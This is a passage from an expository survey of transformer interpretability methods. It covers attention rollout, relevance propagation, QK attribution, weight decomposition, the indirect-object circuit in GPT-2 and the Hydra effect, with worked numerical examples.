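A more accurate map of one layer would still show which positions a head used, not which words. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout to trace the weights back to the input. For a model with L layers, it computes

R = Â_L … Â₂Â₁, where Â = (A + I)/2

A is a layer's attention matrix averaged over its heads. The identity matrix I represents the residual stream, which carries each position's vector forward unchanged. Each row of R estimates how much of each input token has reached the corresponding position.

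Take a model with two tokens and two layers, in which the first token can attend only to itself. In layer 1, the second token gives 0.8 of its attention to the first and 0.2 to itself. In layer 2 it gives 0.2 to the first and 0.8 to itself. Averaging with the identity matrix turns these rows into (0.4, 0.6) and (0.1, 0.9), while the first token's row is always (1, 0). The second row of R is then

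0.1 × (1, 0) + 0.9 × (0.4, 0.6) = (0.46, 0.54)

The first token has a weight of only 0.2 in the last layer's map. Its weight under rollout is 0.46, because the second position had already taken in information from the first token in layer 1.

To test rollout, Abnar and Zuidema trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. They scored each word with a form of leave-one-out that replaces the word with a placeholder. In the last layer, the average rank correlation with these scores was 0.29 for raw attention and 0.71 for rollout. On a sentiment classifier, where they compared against gradients instead, the correlation rose only from 0.09 to 0.13.

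Rollout ignores the value and output matrices, so a sink with almost nothing to pass on counts as much as any other token with the same attention weight. It also ignores the feed-forward layers, and it always assigns half the weight to the residual stream, whatever the size of the head's update. Like raw attention, it can't separate evidence for a prediction from evidence against it. It also doesn't depend on the prediction. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) notes that, for an image classifier, rollout estimates each patch's contribution regardless of which class scores highest.

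In models where each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, a bias towards early tokens also grows with depth. In the two-token example, weight that reaches the first token never returns to the second. Ten more layers like layer 2 would raise the first token's share from 0.46 to 0.81, whatever the tokens meant. Abnar and Zuidema warned of this bias and recommended correcting for it.

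In models that read in both directions, the rows of the rollout matrix R can become almost identical. In *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026) trained transformers to predict a person's age from 72 metabolic and clinical measurements. They measured the largest difference between any two rows on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). It was 0.17 with 3 layers and 0.0000015 with 20, although the models predicted age about equally well. The deepest model's rollout therefore gave practically the same input weights for every position.

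That shared answer was not arbitrary, since it differed from the nearly uniform one that untrained networks produced. On average, between half and about three-quarters of rollout's top six variables were also in the top six of a gradient-based method. Across all 72 variables, though, the two rankings were almost uncorrelated. Biccari and colleagues therefore treat rollout as a description of how attention spreads, not as an explanation of the prediction.

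### From the prediction back to the input

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works backwards from the model's output score. It divides the score among the inputs to the last step, then divides each share among the inputs to the step before, and continues until it reaches the words. The total stays the same throughout. For example, if a neuron adds contributions of 4 and 2, the first receives two-thirds of the neuron's share. Unlike rollout, LRP accounts for values and feed-forward layers, and its scores can be negative.

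Attention is difficult for LRP because it multiplies quantities that both depend on the input, and there is no obvious way to divide credit for a product. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) examines AttnLRP, a version for transformers that splits the credit equally, using the example of 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. If a network first multiplies 2 by 3, AttnLRP assigns 12 to the 4 and 12 to the product of 2 and 3, which it then splits into 6 each. If the network first multiplies 3 by 4, the 2 gets 12 and the others get 6 each. AttnLRP therefore explains the two networks differently, even though they compute the same function. Leave-one-out treats them alike, since setting any of the three numbers to zero reduces the output by 24.

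The softmax is another source of error. AttnLRP approximates it with a straight line around the current scores, which can be inaccurate for a change as large as removing a word. An older version, CP-LRP, avoids the softmax by treating the attention weights as constants and passing all the relevance through the values. You et al. compared both methods with leave-one-out scores for BERT classifiers. On SST, the average correlation was 0.22 for AttnLRP and 0.52 for CP-LRP. On the longer IMDb reviews, it was 0.25 and 0.26. For rollout, it was 0.08 on SST and 0.04 on IMDb.

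Skipping the softmax clearly helped on short texts, but even the better method agreed only moderately with leave-one-out. Leave-one-out is also an imperfect standard, because it can miss words that duplicate each other's evidence. When You et al. instead removed words cumulatively in order of relevance, AttnLRP did slightly better than CP-LRP on SST. Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that every method of this kind relies on assumptions, which researchers should report. The main assumption in LRP is the rule for dividing relevance.

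### Finding the heads that supply an answer

Researchers who want to know what one head contributed to one answer can use a more direct calculation. Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, compute

φ = u · (αW_O v)

where v is the value vector at the position the head reads from, W_O is the head's output matrix, and u is the row of the unembedding matrix for the correct token. The result is the amount that the head, reading from that position, directly adds to the token's logit (apart from the effect of layer normalisation).

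They used this to look for retrieval heads, which find information in a long text. An established method selects heads whose most-attended token is the one the model then produces. This works when the model copies its answer from the text, but not when it has to infer the answer. In their illustration, the relevant passage mentions the Eiffel Tower and the answer is "Yuki". One head gives "Eiffel Tower" a weight of 0.30 but adds almost nothing to the logit of "Yuki". Another gives "Eiffel Tower" a weight of only 0.08 but adds 1.3 to that logit, so an attention-based score would choose the wrong head.

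LOCOS scores a head by adding up its contributions from the relevant passage and subtracting its contributions from an equivalent length of surrounding text. In Qwen3-8B, ablating the 50 highest-scoring heads reduced the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones from 0.401 to 0.000. Ablating the 50 heads chosen by the best of the earlier attention-based methods reduced it only to 0.292, and ablating random heads made little difference. The model could still recall facts and do arithmetic without the LOCOS heads, so the ablation had not simply broken it.

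Gema and colleagues also ablated heads that raised the correct token's logit mainly by reading from elsewhere in the text, and performance barely changed. They ran this control because removing heads that raise that logit might be expected to make the answers worse.

Only part of the improvement came from the OV circuit. When Gema and colleagues kept the comparison with surrounding text but used attention weights instead of φ, ablating 50 heads reduced the overlap to 0.148. About half of the gap between 0.292 and 0.000 therefore has another source. LOCOS clearly beat this control on three of six models and performed similarly on two. On the sixth, Gemma-3-27B, the control did better, reducing the overlap to 0.118 with 20 heads ablated, compared with 0.369 for LOCOS.

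LOCOS also counts only a head's direct effect on the logit, not its effect through later layers. When Gema and colleagues ranked individual heads in Qwen3-8B by activation patching, only two of the top ten matched those from LOCOS. The ablations support the claim that the selected heads matter as a group, but not that each one is essential.

### Why one score per word is not enough

Most of these methods give each word a single number, which readers naturally take as the amount the word added to the prediction. *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* (Leemann et al., 2024) proves that transformers can't work this way in general. An additive model gives each word a fixed score and sums the scores, so the review "perfect perfect" should score higher than "perfect". In a transformer, both copies of the word have the same value vector. Attention averages them with weights that sum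 to 1, so the output is the same as for a single copy. The same argument applies at each later layer.

The proof leaves out information about word order, which a model could in principle use to count the repetitions. Leemann and colleagues therefore trained ordinary transformers, including BERT and GPT-2, on artificial data in which every word had a fixed score. The models' outputs stayed almost constant when "perfect" was repeated many times.

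They propose describing each word with two scores. In their model, SLALOM, the value v is the word's effect on its own, and the importance s determines how much it counts alongside other words. The log odds of a positive prediction are

Σᵢ αᵢvᵢ, where αᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

Suppose "brilliant" has a value of 3 and an importance of 2, while "the" has a value of 1 and an importance of 0. Together they get weights of 0.88 and 0.12, and the log odds are 2.76. "The" by itself gives log odds of 1, but adding it to "brilliant" lowers the log odds from 3 to 2.76, so no single score for "the" can describe both effects.

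When Leemann and colleagues removed up to ten words from a text, SLALOM predicted the transformer's new output with up to 70% less error than the next best method. But when they deleted words in order of importance, SLALOM only tied on average with SHAP, an established additive method. SLALOM is a simplified model fitted to a transformer's inputs and outputs, so its importance scores are not the attention weights of any head in the transformer.

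The proof rules out additive scores that hold for every text. Such scores may still be a good approximation for small changes to one text, and contributions such as φ add up exactly within a single head's output. But when a word is removed, softmax redistributes its weight among the others and all their contributions change. A word's contribution in one run therefore doesn't predict how the output would change without it.

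### What the corrections take for granted

Norms, rollout and LOCOS start from the attention weights and trace their effects. Together they can show how much a head moved, roughly which words it came from, and how much it directly raised a particular logit, but not why the head read from that position. AttnLRP does pass some relevance back to the queries and keys, but CP-LRP, which agreed better with leave-one-out, passes none.

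A norm-based map can reveal that an attention sink contributes little, but not why so many heads attend to it, which takes much more work to explain. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) traces the cause in the smallest GPT-2 model. Its heads add a learned constant, the query bias, to every query. This bias raises or lowers each position's score by an amount that doesn't depend on which token is attending, and it strongly favours the first position. The model marks each token's place with a vector called a positional encoding. The first feed-forward layer turns the encoding for position 1 into a vector with a few extremely large entries, and the key matrices align these with the query bias.

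Ran-Milo and colleagues tested each part of this account on 300 short samples of prose, mathematics and code. The table shows the average attention to the first position from tokens in the second half of each sample.

| Change to the model | Attention to the first position |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Erase the first token's embedding but keep its position | 0.561 |
| Set the query bias to zero | 0.251 |
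| Give the first token the encoding for position 2 | 0.017 |
| Zero the three key-matrix columns that match the largest entries | 0.367 |
| Zero three random key-matrix columns | 0.563 |

The sink depends on the first token's position and hardly at all on what the token is. The explanation based on the query bias is specific to GPT-2's design, since many models without that bias also have sinks. It also covers only the simplest case, in which heads favour one position regardless of content. When a head attends to " Ralph" because the current token is "R", the explanation has to include what the model represents at both positions.

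## Why a head reads where it does

Before softmax, a head's score for two positions is a product of their residual streams, with the query and key matrices in between. If a researcher can write each stream as a sum of features, the score becomes a sum with one term for each pair of features. The largest terms show which pairs made the score high. Researchers call this decomposition QK attribution.

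### From one score to many feature pairs

Let x be the residual stream at the query position, where the head adds its output, and let y be the residual stream at the key position, where the head may read. The score is

s = xᵀMy, where M = W_QᵀW_K/√d

A sparse autoencoder rewrites x as

x = Σᵢ aᵢfᵢ + b + e

where fᵢ is the direction of feature i, aᵢ is its activation, b is a constant vector, and e is the error, the part of x that the autoencoder fails to reproduce. In the same way, y = Σⱼ cⱼfⱼ + b + e′. The score is bilinear, meaning that it is linear in x when y is fixed and linear in y when x is fixed. The product therefore multiplies out like ordinary brackets:

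s = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢcⱼ(fᵢᵀMfⱼ) + terms containing b, e or e′

The factor fᵢᵀMfⱼ depends only on the model's weights. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) treats it as a fixed potential for two features to interact, which has an effect only when both are active. (As before, the analyst has to hold layer normalisation fixed. Many models also rotate queries and keys according to their positions, so M depends on the distance between the tokens.)

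In the earlier example, the head at "R" gave " Ralph" a score of 4. Suppose two features are active at each position, with their activations in brackets. The numbers are again invented.

| Feature at "R" | Feature at " Ralph" | fᵢᵀMfⱼ | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fragment "R" (2) | Name beginning with R (1.5) | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Fragment "R" (2) | Person (1) | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Start of a quotation (1) | Name beginning with R (1.5) | 0 | 0 |
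| Start of a quotation (1) | Person (1) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Bias and error terms | | | 0.3 |

Most of the score comes from the match between the fragment "R" and a name beginning with R. Without that pair, the score would be 1, and the attention weight on " Ralph" would fall from 0.89 to 0.29.

The contributions add up exactly to the score, but the attention weight also depends on the scores of the other positions. If the full stop also scored 4, the weight on " Ralph" would drop to 0.48 without any change to the table. Conversely, a feature at "R" that added 3 to the score of every position would top the list for each of them but leave the attention weights unchanged, because adding a constant to all the scores doesn't change the output of softmax. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) reports that query features that raise scores in general usually raise them by similar amounts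 everywhere, so the effect disappears after softmax.

### Which heads carry an effect

Most of a large model's attention patterns are irrelevant to any given answer, so Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) combined QK attribution with a way of finding the heads that matter. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* applies this approach to Claude 3.5 Haiku. The team's earlier attribution graphs linked features by their effects on one another but took the attention patterns as given.

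Suppose a source feature at one position influences a target feature at another position in the next layer. The part of this influence that passes through attention is

Σₕ aₛaₜ(vₜᵀOₕVₕvₛ) · αₕ

where aₛ and aₜ are the activations of the source and target features, vₛ and vₜ are their directions, Vₕ and Oₕ are the value and output matrices of head h, and αₕ is its attention weight from the target's position to the source's. Each term in the sum is a *head loading*, the amount of the effect that one head carries. If two heads would convert the source into the target equally well, but one has an attention weight of 0.8 and the other 0.1, the first has eight times the loading. The researcher then applies QK attribution to the heads with the highest loadings.

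The formula works only between adjacent layers. Over longer distances, information can pass through a chain of heads, and the number of possible chains grows exponentially with the number of layers. Kamath and colleagues avoided this by training a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer, so that each link in the graph crosses only one layer. With this method, however, effects that pass through feed-forward layers are no longer linear, and a link may hold only for the prompt under study.

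### Aunt Sally, antonyms and multiple choice

Given the text

I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt

Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally", an example of induction, in which a model repeats what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. The earlier graph showed that information had moved from the first "Sally" to the end of the text, but not why any head attended to "Sally".

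Kamath and colleagues found two steps. First, some heads attend from "Sally" to the "Aunt" before it, mainly because features for first names match features for titles such as "Aunt" and "Mr.". These heads record at "Sally" that the previous token was "Aunt". Other heads then attend from the second "Aunt" to "Sally". Their attention scores come partly from a general preference for names and partly from a match with features for names of aunts and uncles.

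To test the second step, the researchers suppressed the "name of aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", but only where they entered the query–key calculation of the selected heads. The model stopped predicting "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts instead. The intervention didn't change the information available for copying, so the result is good evidence that these features affect the answer by directing attention.

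Several matches can operate at once, as in this example with a longer name. When the text mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and later stops at "Aunt Mary", the model adds "Sue". Features for "Mary" match features for "the token after Mary", and aunt-and-uncle features match each other. The two matches contribute separately, so a single label for what the head attends to would leave one out.

Given the French prompt *Le contraire de "petit" est "*, the model answers "grand". The heads that link "small" to "large" attend partly because of "opposite" features at the query position and partly because of adjective features at the key position. When Kamath and colleagues suppressed the "opposite" features, the model's prediction shifted from "grand" towards "petit" and near-synonyms such as "peu" and "faible". Suppressing the adjective features had a similar but smaller effect.

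The third case was a multiple-choice question about the year in which the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The heads that supplied the answer attended to B largely because its tokens carried "correct answer" features. This was partly due to the constant term on the query side, which made the heads favour correct answers even without a multiple-choice question. Features for answering such a question strengthened the preference. The researchers weakened the "correct answer" features on B's tokens and in some runs added them to A's or C's. They report that the model's answers changed in a way consistent with this account, but they could not fully explain how the model had identified 1945 as correct because error terms hid the inputs that came from other tokens.

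QK attribution was most useful when the same information could lead to opposite answers. The model says yes when asked whether a banana is yellow and no when asked whether it is red. In both cases, the answer depended on fairly similar features at "banana", but different heads carried them. Pairs of banana and yellow features raised the scores of one group of heads and lowered those of the other, while pairs of banana and red features did the reverse. Strengthening a "red" feature and weakening a "yellow" one in the queries of these heads changed the answer from yes to no. Kamath and colleagues had expected the model to work out the correct colour first and then compare it with the one in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this.

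These interventions show that the features affected the answers, but the interventions were imprecise. In the "Sally" experiment, the researchers had to alter roughly 3–10% of the model's heads at once. They suspect that when one head stops attending to a position, later heads compensate. When they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, they got the same effect by altering fewer than half as many. The evidence is therefore stronger for the role of a group of heads than for the role of any one head.

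Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* extends the method beyond Anthropic's own models. It provides similar lists of feature pairs for Qwen3-1.7B, an open model, using replacement attention units trained by the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University.

### Competition between positions

Kamath and colleagues could list the contributions to every position's score, including negative ones, but could not automatically find which contributions decided between positions. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by explaining the attention weight instead of the score.

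ACC++ applies singular value decomposition to the query–key matrix, so it needs no sparse autoencoder. The decomposition splits the matrix into pairs of directions, one for the query side and one for the key side. A candidate cause of attention is the output of one earlier component along one of these directions. ACC++ estimates how much each candidate affects the attention weight, then removes candidates one at a time, starting with the strongest, until the weight falls below a threshold. It recalculates the softmax after each removal, so a candidate that raises all the scores equally is credited with no effect.

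An earlier version of ACC++ used a linear approximation to the softmax. On sentences in which Gemma-2 2B had to identify who received something, it traced an average of 7,086 connections per prompt, while ACC++ traced 215. Many of the connections in the larger graphs were therefore unnecessary for explaining the attention.

Shorter lists of causes are useful only if people can understand the causes. Franco and colleagues had one language model describe each cause from the texts that activated it most, and another judge whether the description fitted those texts better than random ones. In GPT-2 Small, 63% of causes passed, compared with 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B, the largest of the three models. The researchers note that this test distinguishes meaningful patterns from noise but does not fully measure the quality of a description.

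### The same head on other texts

An explanation of one prompt may not describe what a head usually does, and Kamath and colleagues warned that their labels applied only to the prompts they had studied. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for examining a head across a large sample of text. The tool shows where the head attends most strongly and computes QK attributions for any pair of tokens.

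QK attribution worked well on a head involved in poetry. At the word "gleam", the head attended to the line break after "dream", although "gleam" had not appeared before. The method found a match between a feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line and a feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. The head then copied information about the line break, as an ordinary induction head copies whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the same word. This head differed only in matching sounds instead of identical tokens.

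Another head, in an early layer, was already known for its role in measuring the width of a line of text. HeadVis revealed three unrelated jobs:

- It attends from one line break to a previous one, which helps the model to measure line width.
- It attends between parts of a long word, such as from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability".
- It attends between the two parts of a year, such as from "776" to "1" in 1776.

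The head's queries, keys and outputs formed separate clusters for these three jobs, which accounted for most of the examples the researchers examined. When the input was a year, QK attribution found a match between features for the token "1" and features for the three digits after it. This suggested that the head handled every year from 1000 to 1999, all of which the tokenizer splits this way. But when Luger and colleagues tried different years in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986. Neither the attention patterns nor the attributions had revealed this limit. Even a correct attribution for 1776 doesn't show how the head will treat 1990.

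HeadVis also led to a broader account of a head from the multiple-choice study. None of the texts that activated this head most strongly contained a multiple-choice question. They included sentiment classification and dialogue, and in each case the head matched features for content the model had marked as relevant with features for being about to produce such content. The features differed between tasks, and several were nearly perpendicular in the residual stream, but the head's key matrix mapped these close together. Luger and colleagues therefore think the head has one general function. They are not certain, because they have examined only a handful of examples this way and have no description precise enough to test on others.

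This broader role helps with an objection to the multiple-choice account. The LessWrong post *Correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice* points out that when the options come before the question, the model processes them without the information needed to identify the correct one. Llama 3.1-70B-Instruct still answered 91.8% of a set of easy science questions correctly in this format, compared with 98.6% when the question came first. Nearly the same heads contributed directly to the correct answers in both formats, and the post concludes that "correct answer" features cannot be the main mechanism. But the same heads may match different features in each format, as with the head in HeadVis. The post acknowledges that a list of heads does not fully describe the mechanism, and its experiments covered only Llama models. Its results do show that the explanation for the 1945 question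 cannot cover every multiple-choice question.

Luger and colleagues understood a fourth head less well, but it seemed to attend between places that did not belong together. To test this, they wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to one country, when one of them was foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any other city.

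The weights suggest that the head gives low scores to a country's own cities, which leaves more attention for the foreign one. In the residual stream, the vectors for a country and its own cities were somewhat similar, with an average cosine of +0.17 (on a scale from −1 for opposite directions to +1 for identical ones). After the head's query and key matrices transformed them, the average was −0.47, compared with close to zero for cities in other countries.

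Yet this rule explained little of the head's behaviour on ordinary text. Some examples with strong attention did not involve places, and others involved only places from the same region. A 98% success rate on sentences written to test a hypothesis shows that the mechanism exists, but it does not measure how much of the head's behaviour the mechanism explains.

In one puzzling example, from a text about a trip to Zambia, the same head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh", with a weight of 0.87. QK attribution showed that the strongest match was between an Ivory Coast feature at "Ivory" and a Zambian feature at "a". An earlier head had attended from "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian charity, and written Zambian features at "a". No one could have discovered this from the tokens alone.

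When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08, as the rule predicts. The median weight for 51 other African countries was 0.27. This is higher than for Zambia but far below the original 0.87, so a mismatch between countries explains only part of the attention in this case.

### Explaining attention without a dictionary of features

QK attribution depends on a sparse autoencoder to supply the features, and its errors can hide important parts of an explanation. Besides ACC++, two other recent methods work without one. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, start from a property that the researcher suspects the head of matching, such as whether an item belongs to the category named in the prompt. They collect many query vectors q and key vectors k and compute

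ΔC = E[qkᵀ | match] − E[qkᵀ | no match]

where E stands for the average. Each entry of qkᵀ multiplies one coordinate of the query by one coordinate of the key. Anything that is the same whether or not the property matches cancels out in the subtraction. For example, if a head encoded the category only in the first coordinate of its queries and keys, only the top-left entry of ΔC would differ from zero. In general, singular value decomposition of ΔC reveals how many dimensions the property occupies and which directions they are.

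Lee and colleagues first trained small attention heads on artificial data whose structure they knew. The method recovered the correct number of dimensions as long as the head had enough dimensions for all the properties. When the head had too few, it compressed the properties into shared dimensions, and the method no longer separated them properly.

They then applied the method to Llama 3.1-8B. Some of its heads attend to the items in a list that belong to a requested category, such as fruits or vehicles, and each of the five categories they tested occupied a single dimension. Swapping the keys of two items within these dimensions moved much of the attention from one item to the other, far more than swapping random dimensions did. Some of the attention did not move, so these heads must also use something else.

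A second test used prompts that put objects in labelled boxes and asked which box held a given object. A model can find the box by the object's identity or by its place in the order. Order usually took up two or three dimensions and identity nine or ten. Swapping the keys in either set of dimensions shifted some attention to the wrong box, and swapping them in both shifted most of it. The researchers could also divide each score into a part due to order, a part due to identity and an unexplained remainder. In one example, the part due to order favoured a wrong box, an error that the final attention weights might not have shown.

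The contrastive method needs no training, and it measures how much of the score it leaves unexplained. But researchers have to know which property to look for. They could have used the method to test the hypothesis that a head matches countries with foreign cities, but it would not have led them to that hypothesis.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, look for the parts automatically by decomposing the weights. They write each weight matrix as a sum of simple matrices that each read from one direction and write to one direction. Training favours decompositions in which each input needs only a few of these parts. The model must also behave normally when the researchers remove the unneeded parts in various combinations, including those chosen to do as much damage as possible.

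Decomposing the query and key matrices splits the attention score into pairs again, this time of weights instead of features:

s = Σ꜀ Σ꜀′ (xᵀv꜀)(u꜀ᵀRu′꜀′)(v′꜀′ᵀy)

Here the query part c reads from direction v꜀ and writes to u꜀, the key part c′ reads from v′꜀′ and writes to u′꜀′, and R accounts for the distance between the two tokens. These parts come from the machinery that computes the score, unlike a list of features, and they can span all the heads in a layer.

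Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. One head in its second layer attends mostly to the previous token, and researchers would normally call it a "previous-token head". But the query part most involved in this behaviour also had substantial weights in other heads. Removing that part sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly, while removing other query parts made no noticeable difference. A single head was therefore the wrong unit for explaining this behaviour. The same may be true in larger models, which could be another reason Kamath and colleagues had to alter so many heads at once.

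Other parts had narrower roles. One query part responded to verbs such as "is" and "seems" and interacted strongly with a key part that responded to "it". Together they made the model attend from the verb to "it" in phrases such as "it is". They also did this when "it" belonged to an unrelated earlier sentence, a mistake that a label such as "detects 'it is'" would hide.

*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) gives another example, using a different decomposition of the weights. In the prompt "When Mary gave John the book, he thanked", one pair of query and key units lowered the score of "When" and raised the scores of most later tokens. Removing the query unit reversed this pattern. This was the clearest response among the cases the researchers tested, so it shows what such a method can find but not how often it succeeds.

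The decomposition by Bushnaq and colleagues also lost some of the model's ability. When they kept only the parts that their method classified as necessary for each input, the model's prediction loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94, which the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. Removing the other parts was not always safe. When they searched for a harmful combination of removals, the KL divergence between the model's predictions and the original ones reached 0.83 after 20 steps and 25.3 after 160. They argue that complete resistance to such a search would be undesirable, but they have not settled how much resistance a faithful decomposition should have.

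## When a chain of components is an interpretable routing pathway

An explanation of one head's attention covers a single step, but most predictions depend on several. For example, one head gathers information, a later head uses it to determine which positions to attend to, and another copies something into the output. Researchers call the components and connections that carry out such a behaviour a circuit. Its routing pathway is the chain of steps that select, move and use information to produce the output.

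### How heads combine

A head affects later heads through what it adds to the residual stream. This can change what a later head looks for (its query), how strongly a position attracts attention (the key at that position) or what the later head copies (the value). In the "Aunt Sally" example, the heads that recorded "Aunt" at the position of "Sally" changed later heads' keys at that position.

Ordinary activation patching can't isolate such a connection, because it changes a head's output for every later component at once. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced path patching, which changes only what a chosen receiver gets from a chosen sender:

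1. Run the model on an original sentence and an altered one, and store the activations from both.
2. Swap in the sender's output from the altered sentence, hold all other attention heads at their original outputs, and calculate what the receiver would now read.
3. Give the receiver this input, recompute everything after it as normal, and record how the answer changes.

If the receiver is the final logits, the result measures the sender's direct effect on the answer. If it is another head's query, the result measures how much the sender affects the answer by changing where that head attends.

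### The indirect-object circuit

Wang and colleagues applied path patching to GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads. Given the text

When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to

the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. Their main measure was the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Over 100,000 sentences of this kind, the difference averaged 3.56, and the model preferred the correct name 99.3% of the time. The altered sentences used the same templates with three unrelated names, so that no name was repeated.

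Working backwards from the output, the researchers found three late heads that directly raised the logit difference, and called them name movers. From the last word, these heads attended to "Mary" with an average weight of 0.59. To check that the heads copied what they read, the researchers passed the vectors for various names through each head's OV circuit and converted the results to logits. The original name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

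A name mover would also copy "John" if it attended to it, so the researchers next looked for what made it attend to "Mary". Path patching into the name movers' queries led to four "S-inhibition" heads (S stands for the subject, John), and path patching into the values of those heads led to earlier heads. The full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes.

| Class | Reads from → writes to | Role |
|---|---|---|
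| Previous token | First "John" → "went" | Records that the previous word was "John" |
| Duplicate token | First "John" → second "John" | Signals that the name is a repeat, and where it first occurred |
| Induction | "went" → second "John" | Sends a similar signal by another route |
| S-inhibition | Second "John" → last word | Steers the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | "Mary" → last word | Copies the name to the output |
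| Negative name mover | Names → last word | Lowers the logit of the name it reads |
| Backup name mover | Names → last word | Copies the name if the name movers are missing |

The S-inhibition heads send two signals, one containing the repeated name and the other containing information about where it first occurred. Wang and colleagues separated the two by patching in activations from sentences that changed only one of them. Changing the position signal in the duplicate-token and induction heads reduced the logit difference at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads themselves. Changing the name but keeping its position had less than 8% of that effect. The circuit therefore works largely by passing on information about the name's position.

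### What the scores measured

Wang and colleagues scored the circuit on three criteria. Let F be the average logit difference, M the whole model and C the circuit. They ran the circuit by replacing the output of every head outside it with that head's average over the three-name sentences.

*Faithfulness* requires the performance gap between the model and the circuit, |F(M) − F(C)|, to be small. The gap was 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance. This figure covers only attention heads, because the researchers left all the feed-forward layers in place. When they removed every feed-forward layer after the first, the model could no longer do the task.

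*Completeness* requires the circuit C and the model M to perform similarly when both lose the same heads. For every subset K of the circuit, |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| should be small. Suppose a model contains two identical routes, either of which is enough to produce the answer. A circuit with only one route would be perfectly faithful, but removing that route would disable the circuit and leave the model unaffected.

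Testing every subset would take too long. The differences were small for random subsets and for whole classes of heads, but a search designed to find bad cases found a difference of 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. Most of the subsets from this search mixed heads from several classes in ways the researchers couldn't interpret.

*Minimality* requires every head in the circuit to matter in at least one condition. The researchers removed each head after removing others that might substitute for it. Removing the head then changed the score by at least 1% of the original logit difference in every case, a low threshold but enough to rule out irrelevant heads.

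Faithfulness alone is insufficient, as a comparison with a smaller circuit shows. The smaller circuit left out the negative and backup name movers. Its faithfulness gap was only 0.1, better than the full circuit's, probably because it lacked heads that lower the correct logit. But removing whole classes of heads quickly showed that it was incomplete.

### Before or after "and"

Wang and colleagues did not establish what the position signal represented. Researchers later used sparse autoencoders to break down the outputs of the layers that contain the induction heads. The most important features indicated whether the repeated name had first appeared before or after "and".

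They tested this by patching in activations from sentences with new names and extra text, both at the beginning and between the two occurrences of the repeated name. The repeated name stayed on the same side of "and". The logit difference was about 93%, on a scale where zeroing the outputs of these layers at the repeated name scores 0% and leaving them alone scores 100%. When the researchers instead changed only "and" to "alongside", it was about 43%. The model was therefore not simply counting words or noting which name came first.

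The finding also changed the account of the S-inhibition heads. When "Mary" comes first, they reduce attention to the name after "and", which fits their label. When "John" comes first, the researchers found evidence that the heads also increase attention to the name after "and", which is now the correct answer.

Franco and colleagues found a similar difference using ACC++, which does not rely on sparse autoencoders. Given "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads marked "Kelly" with a signal that a language model described as "second item in a parallel pair". This signal caused one of the original name movers to attend to "Kelly". When the correct name came first, the same head relied on more general cues about sentence structure. The signals it received in the two cases had negative cosine similarity.

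The first account identified most of the pathway correctly but was too vague about the information it carried. Wang and colleagues had shown that information about position mattered, but in a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store", a name's place in the order also determines its side of "and", and their interventions could not separate the two effects. The revision would not have changed the circuit's faithfulness score, which depends on which heads are in the circuit and not on how they are described, so a circuit could score 87% even if the description of every head were wrong.

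### The Hydra effect

When Wang and colleagues removed all the name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads took over their role. The researchers suspected that these backups arose from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so rewards redundancy.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause. They named it after the mythical monster that grows new heads when someone cuts one off. Using 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played, they compared two measures of each layer's importance:

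direct effect = output with the layer changed and all other components held fixed − original output

total effect = output with the layer changed and everything after it recomputed − original output

For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller, even though damage to one layer can spread to others.

Suppose a layer adds 2.0 to the logit of the correct answer. If a researcher ablates the layer and holds the outputs of later layers fixed, the logit falls by 2.0. If the later layers can respond, the logit might fall by only 0.6, because they compensate for the other 1.4. Someone who saw only the 0.6 drop would underestimate the layer's contribution in the intact model.

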